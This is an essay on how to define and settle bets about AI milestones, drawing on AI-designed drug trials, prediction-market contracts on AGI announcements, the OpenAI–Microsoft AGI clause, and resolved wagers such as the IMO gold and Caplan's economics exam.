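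Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is much further along. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One of Insilico's programs ranked a protein called TNIK near the top of a list of possible targets, and another generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, and that 78 healthy people then took part in a phase 1 trial.

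In the next trial, 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those taking the placebo, but each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) also notes a wide margin of error for the placebo group and inconclusive results on quality of life.

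Insilico decided to skip the larger phase 2 trial that would normally follow in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The phase 3 trial began in July 2026 and should enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks each. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose, so the full result is unlikely before 2028.

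No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA is due to rule on in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. The same question arises for cancer. In 2025 Relay Therapeutics began a phase 3 trial of zovegalisib, a breast cancer drug that its scientists had found partly through long computer simulations of how the target protein moves. If the trial succeeds, each side of a bet that specified only "discovered by AI" would have a strong incentive to classify those simulations in its own favor.

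AI-discovered drugs have a mixed record in clinical trials. Bilodeau reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) that they have done better than other drugs in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last into later trials. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug's potential to treat the nerve disease ALS, but the drug failed to get beyond an early trial. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, so a program could do well there by designing harmless molecules, even if it were no better than people at choosing targets that matter.

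### Who made the discovery

None of the four projects was the work of a general system alone. C2S-Scale is a specialized model, like the programs that predict protein structures. Its usual tasks resemble the one in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026), which has it choose a cell's type from a list. Rentosertib came from separate programs for finding targets and designing molecules, with people handling the steps in between. The co-scientist and Robin are better evidence of generality because general-purpose language models do their reasoning, but people designed the sequence of steps. Robin's data analysis also relied heavily on instructions written by experts.

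Choosing the problem is a large part of research, which is why Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge calls for an AI that chooses its own questions. In the C2S-Scale project, people had already decided to target cold tumours, to expose them through antigen presentation and to look for a drug that worked only alongside interferon, so the model only had to search a list of drugs. An automated laboratory could probably test 4,000 drugs on cells within a few weeks, so the model may mainly have saved the team some work. However, the model used data from patients' tumours, whose interaction with the immune system is hard to reproduce in a dish.

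The objection that people did the physical work is weaker. Senior scientists seldom run their own experiments, but they still get the credit when a technician's results confirm their idea. However, people in a laboratory also make small decisions. Robin's plan was to feed the eye cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they had them on hand. If someone had to make many such changes to rescue a poor plan, that person should get more of the credit.

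Novelty is harder to judge because earlier work nearly always contains some hint of a finding. Silmitasertib was a cancer drug long before C2S-Scale. *CX-4945*, which uses the drug's older name, reports that it had completed phase 1 and was in phase 2 for bile duct cancer, and had held US orphan drug status, which is for rare-disease treatments, since January 2017. There was also some evidence that it affected the immune system. *Protein kinase CK2α is overexpressed in classical hodgkin lymphoma* reports that it reduced PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to hold off immune cells. Azizi and Perozzi acknowledge this link but say that nobody had reported the drug's effect on antigen presentation. They also count 10% to 30% of the model's hits as already known.

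Robin had a more direct hint. Ghareeb and colleagues traced its first successful drug suggestion to a single paper, which had already shown that the drug helped the same kind of eye cell clear debris. Ripasudil belongs to the same class of drugs, which others had suggested for the wet form of the disease. Robin connected these findings and applied them to the dry form. Many human discoveries also consist of connecting old papers, so it seems unfair to give an AI no credit for doing the same, but this is a smaller achievement than finding a mechanism that nobody had suspected.

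Patent law usefully separates novelty from obviousness. An invention generally isn't novel if one earlier document describes all of it. If no single document does, the invention can still be obvious, meaning that a person with ordinary skill in the field would have reached it by combining published work. By that standard, ripasudil for dry macular degeneration looks novel, though lawyers could argue at length about whether it was obvious. Requiring only novelty would work better for a bet, because a judge can check it with a thorough search.

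Patent law is much less useful for deciding how much credit an AI deserves. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to patent a food container and an emergency light with his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. Under the US patent office's guidance of November 2025, AI is a tool, much like laboratory equipment, and the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. If no person conceived it, there is no inventor to name and the patent is invalid.

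Scientific journals also don't accept AI as an author, but for a different reason. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds that an author must take responsibility for the work, which a program can't do, and it requires authors to disclose how they used AI. Robin's paper therefore lists only people as authors, although it credits Robin with all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses, and the main figures.

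A drug company thus needs to name a human inventor to protect a patent that may be worth billions, but it may also want to tell investors that its AI did everything. *AI Meets IPF*, written by rentosertib's developers, describes the target and the drug design as "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence", while any US patent on the molecule has to name human inventors. A judge needs to see the working records rather than rely on either account.

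### What a successful trial proves

The best argument for using this feat as a test is that the treatment has to work in patients. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so an AI can't improve the result by being persuasive, as it might with a jury or the judge of a Turing test. The developers register the trial's main goal in advance, and a regulator with no stake in the bet examines the data. *AI Meets IPF* describes AI drug discovery as still looking for "its first big win", after more than a decade of work and much excitement. If clever writing were enough to pass this test, the field would presumably have passed it by now.

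The reply is that a trial tests the drug and provides very little evidence about whoever discovered it. In the 1960s Barnett Rosenberg was studying how electric fields affect bacteria when he noticed that they had stopped dividing. The cause was platinum from his electrodes, and the work led to cisplatin, one of the most important cancer drugs. Cisplatin's trials would have had the same results if Rosenberg had designed the molecule from first principles or picked it at random.

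A single success is also weak statistical evidence of skill. Suppose that a forecaster wonders whether an AI is twice as good as the industry at choosing cancer drugs, so that 10.6% of its choices would get from phase 1 to approval instead of 5.3%. One approval only doubles the odds that it is. If a company takes 20 drugs of ordinary quality into phase 1, and they succeed or fail independently, it has a

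1 − 0.947²⁰ = 66%

chance of at least one approval, and it could then announce that its AI had discovered a cancer treatment. To show that the AI was unusually good, the company would have to publish its failures too.

The evidence is also out of date by the time it arrives. Insilico had settled on rentosertib by early 2021, well before ChatGPT came out. If the phase 3 trial succeeds in 2028, it will show that the drug works, but forecasters will learn almost nothing from it about the AI systems of 2028.

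I would not conclude from this that the trial is useless.

Unlike a press release, it excludes drugs that don't work, but a bet also needs separate evidence of what the AI contributed.

### A draft criterion

The following wording asks for both.

> The answer is yes if one AI system proposes a cancer treatment by December 31, 2030, and the treatment succeeds in a randomised trial that reports by December 31, 2042. The trial must have at least 100 patients, compare the treatment with a placebo or standard care, and meet a preregistered main goal of longer survival or a longer time before the cancer grows. People may tell the system which type of cancer to work on, but not which target, mechanism or class of drug. The system must choose the target and the drug, plan the laboratory experiments and interpret the results. People may carry out the experiments and run the trial. Before any laboratory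 test of the drug for this use, the developer must give an independent auditor the proposal and the system's full records up to that point, and add later records as the work goes on. Each developer may deposit no more than three proposals. No earlier publication, patent application or registered trial may have proposed the same drug, or another drug with the same target, for the same type of cancer.

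The judge uses the date of the deposit, because that is when the AI showed the ability. If a drug that the system proposed in 2028 succeeds in a trial in 2039, the judge records 2028, since the trial only confirms that the proposal was good.

A new molecule proposed at the end of 2030 would, at average speed, finish phase 2 around the end of 2039, so the later deadline allows about three years of delay. The criterion doesn't require approval, because a company may abandon a good drug for lack of money, and waiting for the review would add several years. It doesn't accept tumour shrinkage, because a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. A longer time before the cancer grows is also an imperfect sign of longer survival, but it is a better one than shrinkage, and trials can measure it much sooner than survival.

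"One AI system" may run specialised programs, including protein-structure predictors, as a human chemist would, but it must decide for itself when to use them and how to interpret their output. This excludes C2S-Scale, which searched for a mechanism that people had chosen, and a chain of separate programs like the one behind rentosertib. Robin comes closest to meeting the requirement, but it follows a fixed sequence of steps, and a developer would have to let it plan its own work.

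The limit of three proposals stops a developer from depositing thousands and waiting for a lucky one, but it doesn't remove luck altogether. By BIO's figures, a cancer drug that enters phase 1 has a 12% chance of getting through phase 2, so if three ordinary drugs entered phase 1, there would be about a 32% chance of at least one getting through phase 2. A "yes" would therefore show that an AI had done a drug discoverer's work from the choice of target onwards, but not that it had done the work better than people do.

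The novelty rule deliberately lets an AI combine hints from old findings, as Robin did. It is strict about targets, so an AI may not move a known approach from one drug to a similar one. A professional patent searcher could check this in a few days without having to decide what would have been obvious to an expert.

The main drawback is that the bettors may have to leave their money with someone for well over a decade. They could settle much earlier by accepting cell tests that two independent laboratories had repeated. But they would then be betting on whether an AI can have a promising idea about cancer, and the 2025 results suggest it already can, at least when people choose what to test.

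## Who decides, and what happened when such questions came due

The draft criteria for the journalism prize and the cancer treatment both rely on an independent auditor, whom the bettors would have to find and pay. Most people who bet on AI use a cheaper method, relying on a published statistic, the person who wrote the question or an AI company's own announcement. Several of these bets and forecasts have come due, and who or what decided them sometimes affected the result as much as what AI had done.

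### Statistics that somebody else publishes

Bettors can settle a bet with a published statistic, which neither of them controls and anyone can look up. The growth bet between MacAskill and Moll uses one from a government agency. But a publisher can revise a number or stop producing it. The organisers of the Loebner Prize similarly stopped holding the contest while its silver medal was still a condition in forecasting questions.

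Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 did. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' powers of persuasion from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was 40%. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI then removed persuasion from its list of risks, so the question ended without an answer. Some forecasters had expected OpenAI to play down its risks, but it raised its ratings in all three other areas.

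Benchmark scores can be unstable too. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the best score of 2025 on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and later changed it to 72.6%. The year's best result on RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning, covered only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thought other models might well have beaten it if anyone had tested them. A bet on a benchmark should therefore specify the version, the date the score will be read, and what happens if nobody tests the best model.

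### Judges with a stake

A panel can decide questions that no statistic covers, such as whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer. But bettors then have to predict the panel's decision as well as what AI will be able to do, often before they know who will be on the panel.

Having a question's author decide the result is cheaper than using a panel, and the author knows what the question was meant to find out. But authors can trade in their own markets, as Reeves did while he was still changing his definition of AGI. An author who has bet on "no" gains by reading an unclear result strictly. Even an honest author has an advantage over other traders, who don't know how the author will rule. Authors could avoid these problems by not trading, or by letting someone else decide once they have traded.

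In some private bets, one of the bettors is the judge. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The change must be "plausible — according to Bryan Caplan", so Karnofsky can win only if Caplan rules against himself. This could work, because a reputation for paying up is probably worth more than $5,000 to Caplan, who is known for his public bets.

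On Polymarket, a betting site that uses cryptocurrency, somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody else challenges it. Disputes can go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. People with more tokens have more votes, and they may also have bet on the outcome. Voters in the minority lose tokens, so the safest vote is for the answer they expect others to choose. That is probably the right answer if the question is whether a score passed 90%, but for a question about AGI it may just be the most popular interpretation of the rules.

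### Betting on an announcement

Betting sites can avoid defining AGI by asking whether a company will announce it, which is much easier to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* complains that real-money sites offer few bets on the most important questions, such as whether larger models will lead to AGI, partly because such questions are hard to resolve.

The table shows three such contracts, two from the exchange Kalshi and one from Polymarket. The prices are from different days in 2026.

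| Contract | What counts as "yes" | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Kalshi) | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Any company (Kalshi) | A company officially and explicitly states that it has achieved AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
| OpenAI (Polymarket) | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created an AGI | 12% by the end of 2026 |

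None of these conditions requires the announcement to be true. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists the source for the first contract's outcome as "verified from OpenAI". A company might claim AGI to attract investors, or keep quiet about a real AGI to avoid regulators. Traders put the chance of an announcement before 2030 at 71% for any company and 44% for OpenAI, perhaps partly because the wider contract would also count an overconfident start-up's claim.

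Even an announcement can be ambiguous. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows that Kalshi excludes phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI". Brockman, an official representative of OpenAI, said of AGI in September, "I do think we're there", but he may only have been giving his opinion. Huang used almost exactly the required words in March when he said "we've achieved AGI", but "we" could have meant Nvidia or the whole industry.

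Polymarket's contract relies on official information from OpenAI and also on "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives it a C for clarity because it has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. Struct shows that 504 traders had put $78,000 through this contract. The 2024 version, which had the same wording, attracted $907,000, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*

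Betting by the company's own staff is another problem. The Information reported that AI companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information, after wagers on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in a week. An employee can profit from knowing a model's release date, but an executive who bets on an AGI announcement could go further and make the announcement.

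### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years a much larger sum depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's rights would end once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) follows the clause from then on in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, and it is too vague to settle a commercial dispute.

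The $100 billion profit threshold in OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement came from investors' contracts. Willison quotes The Information's report that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. The threshold protected Microsoft from losing its rights before its investment had paid off, but it has little to do with intelligence. The Decoder noted that reaching it could take many years, since OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029.

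In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. According to Microsoft (2025), until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service. It would also have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Verification would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, which is a good reason to use outsiders. Microsoft didn't say in its public summary who would choose the experts or what standard they would apply.

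The same agreement made the verdict less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they signed another agreement. Under the terms published in Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. The panel never had to decide whether anything was AGI.

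### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected AGI soon. They were answering a post that gave a greater than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* lists seven milestones, and Barnett and Besiroglu would win an even-odds bet if AI reached no more than one of them by January 1, 2026. They also offered a version with a 2030 deadline, risking $1 to win $3.

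The milestones were:

- more than 80% in every subject of MMLU
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run costing $1 billion or using more than 10³⁰ operations
- the dishwashing robot
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles of driving itself

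The detailed rules are stricter than this list. For the robot, "reliably" means an error rate below 1%, with evidence from at least ten dishes. If the bettors disagreed, they would email the first author of the robot's paper to ask whether the robot met the conditions, so the developer would be the judge. For the car, the bettors would accept only error rates published by Tesla.

Readers argued more about whether the bet tested the disagreement than about its wording. One reckoned that the bet made sense only for people who gave the milestones more than a 70% chance, so somebody who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no obvious reason to accept it. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI was close should find them likely. Others replied that an AI could take over the world without being able to wash dishes. Several also noted that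 winnings are worthless to somebody who expects a catastrophe before the bet pays out.

The conditions were in fact rather generous to the other side. If the seven milestones are independent and each has probability p, the chance that AI reaches at most one is

(1 − p)⁷ + 7p(1 − p)⁶,

which is 50% when p is about 23%. Barnett and Besiroglu needed an average below that, although some of the benchmark scores were already rising quickly. Barnett wrote later that he had not thought carefully about the milestones or noticed that, if past trends continued, he would lose, as he explains on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*

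Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, almost three years early. GPT-4 had come out two days before and averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but that did not prove it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He thought he had not lost yet but very probably would, and that if he won it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid, and one of the winners accepted on the condition that he could reverse the payment if AI progress was unexpectedly slow. He didn't need to, because AI had passed 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad before the deadline.

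### An economics exam

Barnett took the optimistic side of his next bet, against Caplan. ChatGPT had got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold. *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) sets out the terms. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500.

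Caplan marks the exams himself, but the terms limit his discretion. He has to use the same grading scale as for his students. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or Caplan marked it unfairly, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace it with an older exam. If they exclude more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

Three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the midterm on which ChatGPT had failed to impress. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, the equivalent of the fourth-highest score in the class, with an A starting at 60. Barnett had marked the same exam as strictly as he could and also gave it an A, but he wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure the model was good enough to win the bet.

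Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam during training. He later tried it on a new midterm from autumn 2023. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, when an A began at 50. This is a better test than the first, because an AI can't have memorised an exam written after it was trained.

After an AI earned its first A, Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me", but he didn't concede because he still gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett had also paid his $500 in advance, so inflation was reducing the real value of what Caplan would have to return. By early 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. One of his readers had objected from the start that exam results are weak evidence of whether an AI can do a job, and a win for Barnett wouldn't answer that objection.

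### Olympiad gold

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looked for a prediction on which they disagreed and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads in that period.

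Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility rather than money. Christiano suggested that people who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight (0.16/0.08) if an AI won gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much (0.92/0.84) if none did. He later withdrew this as a recommendation because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

Manifold's market on the forecasts, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders then noticed that the two forecasts were worded differently. Christiano had written about an AI "built before the IMO", and Yudkowsky about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. A model released in early 2025 that solved the 2024 problems without having seen them might satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.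 Traders debated this case until Christiano said that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

Christiano later added a long list of conditions. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to earn full marks on enough problems for a gold, within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours a day. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. He would accept the company's own marking if it looked defensible. If Yudkowsky claimed victory from a later attempt, Christiano wrote, "we just weren't predicting the same event". He would have given that looser version a probability of about 10%.

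Most of these details turned out not to matter. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of the contest that their systems had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Yudkowsky did better on the gold medal question, but neither system solved the sixth problem, which was consistent with Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem. A year later, multiple AI systems got full marks.

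Polymarket traders reached the opposite conclusion about much the same achievement. Their market, which drew 929 traders and $1 million, asked whether any AI would get a gold medal by the end of 2025. Struct lists late trades that priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent. The rules named two outside competitions as sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, and required one of them to show that an AI had won its prize. The IMO Grand Challenge requires the winning AI to be open-source. In 2021 Yudkowsky had called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could hide a real ability, and he had based his own forecast on the ability instead. Polymarket has used the same two sources again for 2026, according to Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*

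Manifold also had trouble with the wording of its market. It opened a second version, with prizes worth real money, but appears to have cancelled it on December 9, 2024, the date on which the site shows it as resolved "N/A". A commenter explained that the criteria were not good enough for that kind of market. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had settled most of the disputed points in advance by requiring a result on the 2025 problems, under the human time limits, that reliable publications reported within a month.

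### Cotra's ten predictions

Cotra judged her own ten predictions for 2026. The table summarises the verdicts she published on Planned Obsolescence in August, with the chances she had given in January.

| Area | About 80% likely | In August | About 20% likely | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
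| Planning | Organise a child's party | Unclear | Organise a wedding | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film with two characters | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Making games | A two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Ten hours of a text game, or a visual novel, as good as a named favourite | Clearly not done |
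| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a publishable paper for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Pokémon was easy to score because the game has an ending. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one version in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished another in June after about 50 hours. Slay the Spire 2 was also fairly easy to score. Agents with software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. Another AI had done better at the first Slay the Spire, but Cotra had specified the sequel because an AI could have memorised less about it.

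For the visual novel, some makers were selling games that they advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that most of these games had received more human guidance than the single paragraph her prediction allowed. She still thought that an AI with good general-purpose software could probably meet the strict condition, so she based her score partly on what she believed AI could do, not only on what anyone had shown it doing.

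Cotra had delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and their answers sometimes differed. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised a child's party without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that the prediction had probably not come true. Fable also initially counted the four-minute film as done, but when she asked the models for specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

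The mathematics paper was the hardest to score. AI agents had recently settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra announced on X that her prediction had been beaten. Several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper by themselves. A paper has to tell readers why a result matters and how the proof works, and a proof checker tests neither. Cotra's word "write" covered both doing the mathematics and explaining it, abilities she had expected to arrive together. She called the prediction ambiguous as worded but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She added that AI writing was still so poor that the strict version might not come true by the end of the year.

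Cotra's overall verdict depends on such decisions. Her probabilities implied that AI would reach about five of the ten milestones in 2026. At a steady pace, it would have reached about three by August 13. Counting only Pokémon and the Olympiad problem gives two, which is slightly behind, but adding the visual novel and the paper gives four. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

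### Letter and spirit

The easiest questions to resolve used a test that already had an ending or a marking scheme, such as a video game or an exam. It also helped to fix the number of attempts in advance and to use new problems, so nobody had to argue about luck or memorised answers. Vague wording causes the most trouble when AI is close to the threshold. Nobody disputed the verdict on organising a "typical-complexity" wedding, although the term is imprecise, because AI was nowhere near able to do it.

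Checking the same conditions repeatedly can help settle a bet. The blogger Scott Alexander bet that image generators would learn to draw scenes from complicated descriptions. Models still failed in January 2024, and unconfirmed reports of a success followed late that year. Alexander (2025) counted the bet as won only after ChatGPT met the conditions in June 2025. He could wait for a clear success because his conditions had stayed the same.

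When the wording and the purpose of their bets supported different outcomes, Barnett gave up his remaining chance of winning on a technicality, while Caplan kept his. Both choices seem fair, since either side of a bet is entitled to wait for the deadline. Caplan did admit that his forecast had failed, which told his readers more than an early payment would have.

A technicality can also favor the side that was right. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would officially leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but did not formally leave until 30 days after the deadline, so Caplan won. In the comments on Bet On It, one reader called the win a technicality. Another replied that a loss would have been the technicality, because the real disagreement was about whether the union was about to collapse, and it had not.

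Bettors can make such arguments easier to settle by writing down what they disagree about. Under the terms of the bet with Karnofsky, the thresholds stand for the idea that "Stuff is going to get extremely crazy (due to AI)". Caplan must also judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so he can't reject a real explosion in output just because it doesn't appear in the official statistics.
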